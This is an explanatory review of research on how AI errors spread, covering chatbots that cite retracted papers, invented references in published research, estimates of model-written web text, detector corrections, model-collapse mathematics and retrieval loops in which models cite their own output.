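Labenbacher and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then whether the journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice. A tool succeeded on a paper only if it answered all five questions correctly.

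ChatGPT with GPT-5 succeeded on eight of the 15 papers, Claude on seven, GPT-4 and Gemini on six each, Perplexity on five, and Microsoft Copilot on four. Three tools built for research, Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, succeeded on none. The version of Consensus tested was from July, before the improved result that MIT Technology Review reported.

The scores understate how well the better tools did on individual questions, because a tool had to get all five right for a paper to count. A tool that answered each question correctly 88% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right for only 53% of papers, which was GPT-5's score. But some results may be too high, because a tool passed the overview part if it left out the retracted paper for any reason. In those overviews, Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning for two of the 15 topics, and SciSpace did so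 for eight.

The final question, about why the journal had retracted the paper, also revealed that it had been retracted. Asking it in a separate conversation, about valid papers as well as retracted ones, would show whether a tool invents reasons for retractions that never happened. Labenbacher and colleagues added valid papers only for the two questions about the topic, and tested those papers on newer versions of the tools, so their test cannot give a false-alarm rate.

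### What is missing for current models

No published test of this kind appears to cover the leading models of late 2026 with live search. The newest evidence is two examples from October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017, with no warning about the paper. For a question about the immune system, it recommended a 2015 paper that another journal had retracted in 2024 for falsified data, and called it the "one authoritative citation" to use.

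These are clear failures because the questions asked for trustworthy work. They show that the problem still occurs, but not how often. McIntosh and Agrawal do not state which model answered or whether it searched the web.

Researchers could adapt the design of a larger recent study. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 20 clinical questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each question was asked as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, four times per role, and the citations in the 720 answers were compared with the studies in Cochrane reviews. The average answer found 39.2% of the studies that the reviewers had included. Each doubling of a study's sample size raised the odds that a chatbot would cite it by 50%. If this pattern also holds for retracted trials, chatbots will more often cite the large ones, which can have the most influence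 on a meta-analysis.

Adding questions on topics where some trials have been retracted would make this a test of how chatbots handle retractions. Papers retracted after a model's training data ended would be especially useful. If the model correctly gives the date of a retraction and the reason for it only when search is on, the search tool must have supplied them.

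## Measuring model errors that return to papers and the web

Most model errors in published papers are hard to count because a false sentence looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The main exception is invented references, which are citations to works that do not exist. Anyone can search for a cited title, and such citations were rare before language models began suggesting them.

Counting references invented by models doesn't show how often source errors return, because the models didn't copy those references from the literature. The count does give an idea of how much model output authors publish without checking, including citations to papers they can't have read.

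### Counting references that match no publication

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law), and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

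The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large research indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that did not appear to be academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt to extract the titles reduced this to 1.54%, and they looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some references that fail every search are real. The work may be missing from the databases, or the software may have garbled its title. Zhao and colleagues estimated how common these ordinary failures are from papers written before language models came into wide use, and counted only the increase since then:

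invented share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

Suppose that 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025. Of a million references from 2025, 14,000 would be unmatched, and the method would count 4,000 of them as invented but could not identify which ones.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, began to rise in 2023, and rose fastest from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025.

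| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has the highest rate but a small count because it had only about 40,000 references that month, judging from those two figures. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

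The method also assumes that ordinary failures would have stayed at their earlier level. If authors had started to cite more works that the databases don't cover, the unmatched share would have risen even without language models. But the increase was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts had more signs of model-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more of those signs. Language models are therefore the most likely cause of most of the increase.

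The total is probably too low. A real title with made-up authors counted as a match. In the Google Scholar search, a title also counted as a match if several papers had cited it, even when the search found no record of the work itself. An invented reference that other authors had copied could therefore count as real.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few of a chatbot's suggestions, and that papers written entirely by machine account for little of the increase. In experiments cited by Zhao and colleagues, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. The rates in published papers are far lower, so authors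 must find most of their references in other ways or remove most of the invented ones.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation, because they were spread across many papers that gave moderators no other reason for rejection.

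Peer review removed few of the invented references. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, 85.3% of the invented ones were still there. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since some unmatched references are real works that an editor has no reason to remove. Journals in the top tenth by impact had markedly lower rates of invented references, and those in the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones. Among the rest, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

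Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, without a link to any text, so an invented reference can get its own entry after publication. Zhao and colleagues found that references matching such an entry, but no real publication, have become much more common since 2024 in all four archives. An author who looks up a suspicious title may find it listed and assume that the work exists.

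This resembles the copied misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied, except that a careful author has no original to consult. The number of these entries that spread by copying is unknown. A chatbot could also give two authors the same invented title independently, because models tend to produce likely combinations of words.

### Checking references one at a time

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) found far fewer invented references in a second large audit. Their letter to *The Lancet*, *Fabricated citations*, covers 2.47 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

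Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare the two methods in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. Topaz and colleagues started with references that had a DOI or a PubMed number and checked whether the identifier belonged to the cited work. If it did not, they searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as invented only if they could not find the title in any of them, and they checked some of the results by hand.

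This method could check only 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references, because the other 28.5 million had no identifier. Invented references are probably concentrated among the unchecked ones, because publishers often add identifiers by looking up each reference in a database, and a search for a work that does not exist should find nothing. If so, the audit would mainly detect invented references that carried another paper's identifier.

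This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but they also attributed the whole increase in unmatched references to invention. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues tested how many of the references they flagged were invented, but not how many invented references they missed. Their count of 4,046 is therefore a firm minimum, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues is a better guide to the total but less certain.

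Both studies found rapid growth. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a twelvefold rise, probably in the number of invented references rather than papers. The audit could not determine the cause, and paper mills can invent references without a language model.

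*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined about 742,000 references from 17,842 papers at three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) held in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, that it could not match to a known title. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand and stopped checking a paper once they found one invented reference.

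They found 20 affected papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, had 154 of them, or 3.7% of its papers. One invented reference in an ACL paper listed its authors only as "Y. Zhang and Others" and gave an arXiv number ending in 12345, which belongs to a different paper. Another labeled a 2024 preprint "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024".

These counts are also minimums, because the initial search covered mainly references that mentioned arXiv or a computational linguistics conference. But Sakai and colleagues defined invented references more broadly than Zhao and colleagues. Even when they found a similar paper, they counted a reference as invented if at least two details, such as the title and the authors, were wrong.

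*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found a smaller but similar increase in computing education. It confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main US conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers had at least one.

### What reference checkers catch and miss

Badalova and Mayr used 104 references from three documents to test five tools that look up a paper's references in databases. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors, and works that could not be verified.

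| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Valid references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged valid references about as often as problematic ones, so its flags were useless on this set. Its developers designed it for papers in ACL conference format, and it may do better on those. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, all centred on computing and related fields.

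As with retracted papers, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags in ordinary use. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, 1,000 references would include about three invented ones. RefChecker would probably catch all three but would also flag around 500 valid references. The real number of false alarms may be lower, because the test covered only three documents and one of them supplied 26 of the 33 problems.

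Some false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the record of the cited paper. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct but the publisher's database had stored it wrongly. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, but most of these were missing names, which people often leave out by mistake.

An editor can reduce the work by counting the references the software flags in each paper. Sakai and colleagues found that papers with more flags were more likely to contain an invented reference.

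| Flagged references in a paper | Papers | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

An editor who checked only papers with four or more flags would read 77 reference lists and find an invented reference in most of them, but would miss 236 of the 295 affected papers.

Invented references are easier to avoid than to detect. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from search tools built for research, such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and found that these tools almost never invent them. They retrieve real papers, and ordinary software verifies each citation, so the model has little chance to make one up. The tools can still copy small mistakes from a database or cite a real paper for something it does not say. Checkers that only confirm that a work exists also miss citations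 that misstate what it says.

### Penalties for unchecked references

In May 2026, arXiv clarified its penalties for authors who submit model output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the change on X, writing that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Authors may therefore use language models but are responsible for the models' mistakes.

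arXiv bans authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the model output in their paper. According to CERN Courier (2026), this evidence can be an invented reference or a leftover note from the model, such as one telling the author to insert the actual results. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the ban, authors can post a new paper on arXiv only if it has already been accepted elsewhere. arXiv screens papers with software, and readers can report any the software misses.

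In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that more than 3,000 invented references a month were already appearing there in August 2025, and somebody would have to confirm that each one was invented before banning whoever cited it.

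ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, took a similar approach in 2026. Badalova and Mayr report that its final checks found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers, and that its organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without review. Sakai and colleagues advise against penalising people immediately for an invented reference alone, because an author may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They recommend giving authors tools to check their references before submission.

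Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically at submission and search published papers for invented ones. The search matters because banning invented references from future submissions does nothing about those already in print.

### How much web text models have written

Web pages rarely have reference lists, so researchers cannot count their errors in the same way. Instead, they have measured how many pages contain model-written text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl collections made between January 2019 and August 2026. They included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, and counted text as model-written if a model had generated or edited it.

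They estimate that about 24% of pages contained such text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Sites vary widely around the average. The researchers measured how central each site is using PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. The most central group includes Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

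| Pages | Estimated share with model-written text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

Differences in language or page length alone do not explain the pattern across sites. When Visokay and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for the type of web address, the figures for the most and least central sites changed by less than one percentage point.

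These are shares of all the pages in a crawl, old and new. Visokay and colleagues mention a study by the company Graphite in which the share of model-written text among newly published English articles rose sharply, then levelled off from early 2025 to early 2026. Both results can be right, because the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages have a higher share of model-written text than old ones.

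The share of model-written pages in a training corpus may differ from these figures. The Olmo team kept fewer than one in twenty of the web documents it started with, and its filters may have removed model-written pages at a higher or lower rate than other pages. A developer would have to measure the share again after filtering.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Visokay and colleagues identified model-written text with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of language models. Detectors miss some model-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share of model-written pages.

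The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of model-written pages that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of model-written pages, then

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

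Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% flags 180 of 1,000 pages. The corrected share of model-written pages is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%. At that share, the detector correctly flags 140 of the 200 model-written pages and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 human-written pages, which adds up to 180.

The estimate can change a lot if either number is wrong. With a specificity of 90%, the same 180 flags would imply a true share of 13%. If the detector flagged fewer pages than its error rate predicts for human text alone, the formula would give a negative share, which would suggest that the assumed specificity is too low or the sample is too small.

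The error rate a developer publishes for an AI-text detector may not hold on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of the human-written English text in a standard test set. They then ran it on pages crawled before 2022, when very little model-written text was online, so nearly every flag had to be false. It flagged 4.5% of pages in English only and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A researcher who relied on the 1% figure and the detector's measured sensitivity of about 73% would wrongly conclude that 38% of those mixed-language pages were model-written.

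The researchers ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages to confirm that the flags were false, and it flagged only two. They then estimated error rates for each kind of page, using a statistical model that carries the uncertainty in those rates into the final figures. For English pages, they combined two detectors that work in different ways.

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain. In tests, the detector caught only 36.3% of non-English model-written text. The test texts came from models of around 2023 and did not include French, Spanish or Japanese. If the detector catches 60% of the model-written text on today's pages, for example, the true share would be about 10% instead of 17%.

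### Error rates of model-written pages

The share of pages with model-written text doesn't measure how many errors models add to the web. The 24% includes accurate pages that a person wrote and a model edited, and the other 76% includes false statements that people wrote themselves. Measuring the errors that models add requires checking the pages' content, which nobody appears to have done for a random sample of the whole web. Smaller studies cover newspapers, Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with a language model.

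*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison because it also covers human-written articles. The researchers ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and it labelled 9.1% of them as partly or fully model-written. They then read 100 articles labelled as fully model-written and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of them, compared with 5 of the 100 they read that were labelled as human-written. Typical errors were made-up quotations and wrong statistics and dates.

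A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but language models may not have caused all of it. Newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 used model-written text much more often than larger ones (9.3% of articles against 1.7%), and they may also have fewer editors to check facts. Comparing articles on the same subject from the same newspaper would remove much of this problem. The 41% applies only to articles labelled as fully model-written, while more than two fifths of the flagged articles were a mixture of human and model writing. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector.

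In Wikipedia articles flagged as AI-written, unsupported claims were much more common than invented references. Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new editors, many of them university students, ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the detector flagged 178 of them and that staff spent a month checking these against their sources. Of the flagged articles, 7% cited a source that did not exist. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources for information that was not in them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

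A tool that only checks whether references exist would therefore have passed about 93% of these articles. An unsupported sentence may still be true, so the results do not measure how many statements were false. Wiki Education also did not check a matching set of human-written articles. People make such mistakes too, but Baethge and Jergas found errors in about 17% of quotations in medical papers, far below "nearly every" sentence.

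Wiki Education began warning participants whenever the detector flagged their text, and its staff removed flagged text from live articles. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of student contributions fell from its peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. Some of that fall may have come from students learning to avoid detection, and the organisation has no good way to measure how much model-written text the detector misses.

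In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned adding text from chatbots but still allow AI for translation and minor copyediting. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes errors in articles that paid translators had produced with AI. Editors decided to block any of these translators who received four valid warnings within six months for content that failed verification.

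*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) compares Grokipedia with Wikipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects. A language model extracted up to ten factual claims from each Grokipedia article and checked them against the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The Wikipedia articles supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 19.1%.

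At that rate, an article with 200 factual claims would contradict Wikipedia three or four times. But Wikipedia may be wrong in some of those cases, and the model doing the comparison also made mistakes. When a person reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind, the number of contradictions fell from 33 to 24. Saeed and Razniewski did not check Wikipedia's own claims against independent sources, so their figures can't show which encyclopedia is more accurate.

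Agreement with Wikipedia is also weak evidence of accuracy when the text comes from Wikipedia, because an article that copied a mistake from Wikipedia would count as supported in this test. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that much of Grokipedia was highly derivative of Wikipedia. It also found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including dozens of citations to sites such as Infowars.

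Claims about less famous subjects are harder to check because fewer sources cover them, and a model is more likely to guess about them. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5 mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles without any search tool, then examined a random 1,000. Wikipedia covered only 567 of their subjects. It supported 68.4% of the claims in those 567 articles, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The low rate of contradictions is reassuring only for claims that Wikipedia addresses.

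## Judging whether errors grow over repeated cycles

Models already train on web pages that earlier models helped to write, and Visokay and colleagues put the share of such pages at about 24%. People often merge two questions when they ask whether this makes errors grow. The first is whether models lose variety, so that rare facts, unusual wording and minority views disappear. Researchers call this model collapse, though many also use the term for a general loss of accuracy. The second is whether a particular false claim, such as the misprinted dose of 60 milligrams, becomes more common from one corpus to the next.

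Most of the research concerns whether models lose variety, which is a separate question from whether they repeat a particular error more often. The wrong dose may disappear from the output, along with much else, when a model loses variety, but a model that keeps all its variety may still repeat it more often than the previous model did.

### Why refitting loses variety

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or Gaussian, to them. The researcher draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, discards the real ones, fits a new curve to the artificial heights, and repeats this many times. Each curve has a mean and a variance, which measures how widely the heights are spread.

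The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the data most probable. It sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this variance is a little too small on average. With n heights in each sample,

expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

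For n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance each generation, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. The mean height also drifts, because each sample differs a little from the curve that produced it. After 100 generations, the mean is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the true mean.

Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 heights per sample, 100 generations lose only 1% of the variance. But Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common ways of generating text with language models favour the most probable words, so the output is less varied than what the model learned. If this alone removed 10% of the variance in each generation, only 35% would be left after ten, however large the samples.

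The standard account of the problem comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. Their theorem about Gaussians uses a variance estimate corrected to be right on average, but they prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays level only because the variance grows enormously in a few of them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should judge collapse by a single run, since a developer can't afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

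Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept 10% of it in each generation.

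Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. In one published example, the original model described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". Given the same prompt, the next model wrote about basilicas in Rome and Buenos Aires. The experiment measured how well each model predicted text and did not track whether any particular mistake survived.

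One line in the paper's theory section set the wrong symbol to zero, which would have described models that never train on generated text. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed this small error eight months after the paper's publication.

### Keeping the old data

Nobody deletes the web after training a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that collapse no longer occurs if developers add generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. The example with heights shows why. The first artificial batch is half of the pooled data, the next is a third, and the tenth is only an eleventh, so each new batch moves the fit less than the one before:

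expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/(4n)) × (1 − 1/(9n)) × ...

For n = 100, this never falls below about 98% of the original variance, however many generations follow.

*Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* and *Collapse or Thrive* confirm that replacing data causes collapse in three settings, including the fine-tuning of language models. The first paper also found that accumulating data avoided collapse in all three. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves for simple cases that collapse occurs unless the data is kept or grows fast enough.

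*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on all the accumulated real and generated data can avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained only on real data. In practice, developers train on only a selection of the accumulated data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that errors also appear to level off in experiments that use such a selection, but nobody had proved that they must.

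Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one study of image generators, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped growing. The researchers who ran it counted any increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulating data had prevented collapse. Only one of the eight definitions, the appearance of content that the real data would never contain, comes close to describing the errors relevant to tracing a false claim.

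Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data, and with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of AI models before reaching that point. The researchers do expect AI models to lose rare content, but they can't estimate how much or how quickly.

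Using several different models may slow the loss. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model predicted real text best in the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten. However, pooling can correct a model's mistakes only if the other models don't share them, so it would not remove a wrong dose that all of them learned from the same trial report.

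### What random loss does to a false claim

The simplest model that Shumailov and colleagues analyse applies directly to competing claims. In a corpus of statements about a drug's dose, for example, each generation would be a random sample of the previous one, drawn with replacement and equal in size. Eventually only one version of the dose would remain, and each version's chance of being that one would equal its initial share of the statements.

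If 10% of the statements are false, the false version eventually replaces the true one in 10% of runs and disappears in the other 90%. Its average share across runs stays at 10% throughout. Random loss of variety doesn't favour false claims over true ones, and it usually removes a claim that few texts make.

Often only a few texts contain a correction. A statement that appears once in a corpus has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of the same size drawn with replacement. In the invented case where six documents give the misprinted dose and one gives the correct dose, the correct dose would survive in only one run in seven.

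### A recursion for one false claim

To see when a claim would grow on average, let p be the share of statements on a subject that are false in the current corpus. Let b be the false share in what people write and s the share of statements that models write. The amplification, a, is the false share in the models' output divided by the false share in the corpus they learned from. Then

p(next) = (1 − s) × b + s × a × p

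If s × a is below 1, the false share settles at

long-run p = (1 − s) × b / (1 − s × a)

Suppose that people are wrong 10% of the time.

| Model-written share | Long-run false share, a = 0.8 | Long-run false share, a = 1 | Long-run false share, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 9.4% | 10% | 12% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 10% | 40% |

With an amplification of 1.5, raising the model-written share from 24% to 60% turns a small increase in the false share into a fourfold one. With an amplification below 1, model-written text reduces the error, because the false version is less common in the models' output than in their input. If the model-written share times the amplification (s × a) reaches 1, the formula has no stable value, and the false share keeps rising until the amplification falls, as it must because no share can exceed 100%.

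Even the large increase takes time. At a model-written share of 60%, the false share rises from 10% to 13% after one cycle and about 30% after ten. Growth is slower if old data is kept. When each cycle adds an equal batch of new text to everything already collected, the false share is only about 16% after ten cycles, though it still eventually settles at 40%. Accumulating data therefore limits the loss of variety but only delays the growth of a single false claim.

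Nobody has measured the amplification for a real corpus. The frequency argument suggests an amplification of about 1 for a model that generates text in the proportions it learned. The small models that Churina and colleagues trained on 10% false text had an amplification of roughly 0.7 to 1.4, but an ordinary corpus doesn't contain such concentrated repetition. The amplification in the recursion also depends on people, because checking answers before publishing them lowers the false share.

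The amplification is also unlikely to be constant. A chatbot that always gives its most probable answer will repeat a false claim every time if the claim is in the majority in its training data, and never otherwise. An error could therefore persist after people correct it. Suppose that most documents first gave the drug's dose as 60, and that authors then corrected themselves until only 10% of what people wrote was wrong. If models write 60% of the statements, the false share of the corpus settles at 64%, and each new model still gives the dose as 60. If models write 24%, the false share drops to about 32% in the next corpus. The model trained on that corpus gives the correct dose, 40, and the false share then falls to about 8%. Under these assumptions, the error persists if models write more than about 44% of the statements.

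### What filtering changes

The relevant figure is the model-written share of statements on the subject after filtering. Suppose that 24% of pages are model-written. A filter that discards half of the model-written pages and keeps all other pages would lower the share to about 14%. A quality filter that is twice as likely to keep a model-written page as any other page, perhaps because model-written pages are fluent and tidy, would instead raise it to 39%. With an amplification of 1.5, the long-run false share would be 11% with the first filter and 15% with the second.

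Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of generated text without identifying it. Models are unusually confident about text they have written themselves, so their training method ignores any token that the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. They report that models trained this way could be trained on 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began. In a test of whether models preferred true continuations of Wikipedia passages to false ones, the method did better than ordinary training after several rounds.

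For a single claim, the method could make an error either less or more probable. If a model gives the misprinted dose a probability of 95%, training ignores further documents with that dose, but the model still learns from those that disagree. If the model is equally confident in a correct dose, training would ignore further documents with the correct dose, but the model would still learn from the few that misprint it, making the misprint more probable.

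Removing a model's own output from its training data also has a drawback. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study this as a mathematical game in *Language Generation with Replay*. An opponent picks a hidden set of valid statements and shows them to a generator one at a time, but may also mix in the generator's own earlier output, valid or not. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only new, valid statements.

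Replayed output does no harm when a fixed number of examples is enough for every possible set, but it can make success impossible when the number needed depends on the set. A generator can ignore examples that match its earlier output, but then it also ignores some genuine ones and may learn too little. Likewise, a developer who deletes everything a model might have written could delete independent confirmation of a true claim. The game assumes the worst possible opponent, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would matter on the web.

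### The faster cycle through search

A model can also read its own work through a search tool, without any retraining. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with fetched documents. They took 1,019 questions with no single right answer, such as which video games are the best of all time, and collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited when answering them. A model answered each question ten times from these pages. The researchers then had it turn one or more of its answers into online articles, made those articles available as sources, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds.

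A simulation counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, for questions whose answers were not lists, said essentially the same thing. About 8% of the 1,528 simulations met this definition at the start and 79.6% at the end. In the most realistic design, where the new articles competed with the original pages in a search, about three quarters still collapsed. Nothing similar happened in a control without self-written pages.

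When one article written by the model itself had replaced an original source, answers collapsed for 22.8% of the questions that asked for a list, compared with 28.7% when such articles had replaced every source. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. They cited their own more often partly because those articles answered the question directly. But among pages that scored full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own nearly three times as often.

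Which items survived partly depended on chance. Nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch ended with different lists. In one run of the question about video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at first and in none by the tenth round.

These results concern variety, not factual errors. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because agreed answers to those are usually correct, so nobody knows whether a wrong dose would spread in the same way. Such an error plausibly could, because the researchers told the model not to change its answer when it wrote the article. The simulations also leave out new pages written by people, which would slow the process.

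Druck and Smith show that the conditions for collapse exist, but not that it is happening in real products. Their evidence is that a detector labelled 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 as at least partly AI-written. That figure is not corrected for the detector's mistakes, and most of the questions were about products, brands and similar topics. Both researchers work for Graphite, which has a tool for tracking what chatbots answer.

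### Repetition against credible sources

A search tool could limit such errors if the model gave more weight to reliable sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models on facts about invented people, places and organisations, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each prompt had two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and named a source for each. The researchers measured how much the named sources changed the probability of each answer. On the whole, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

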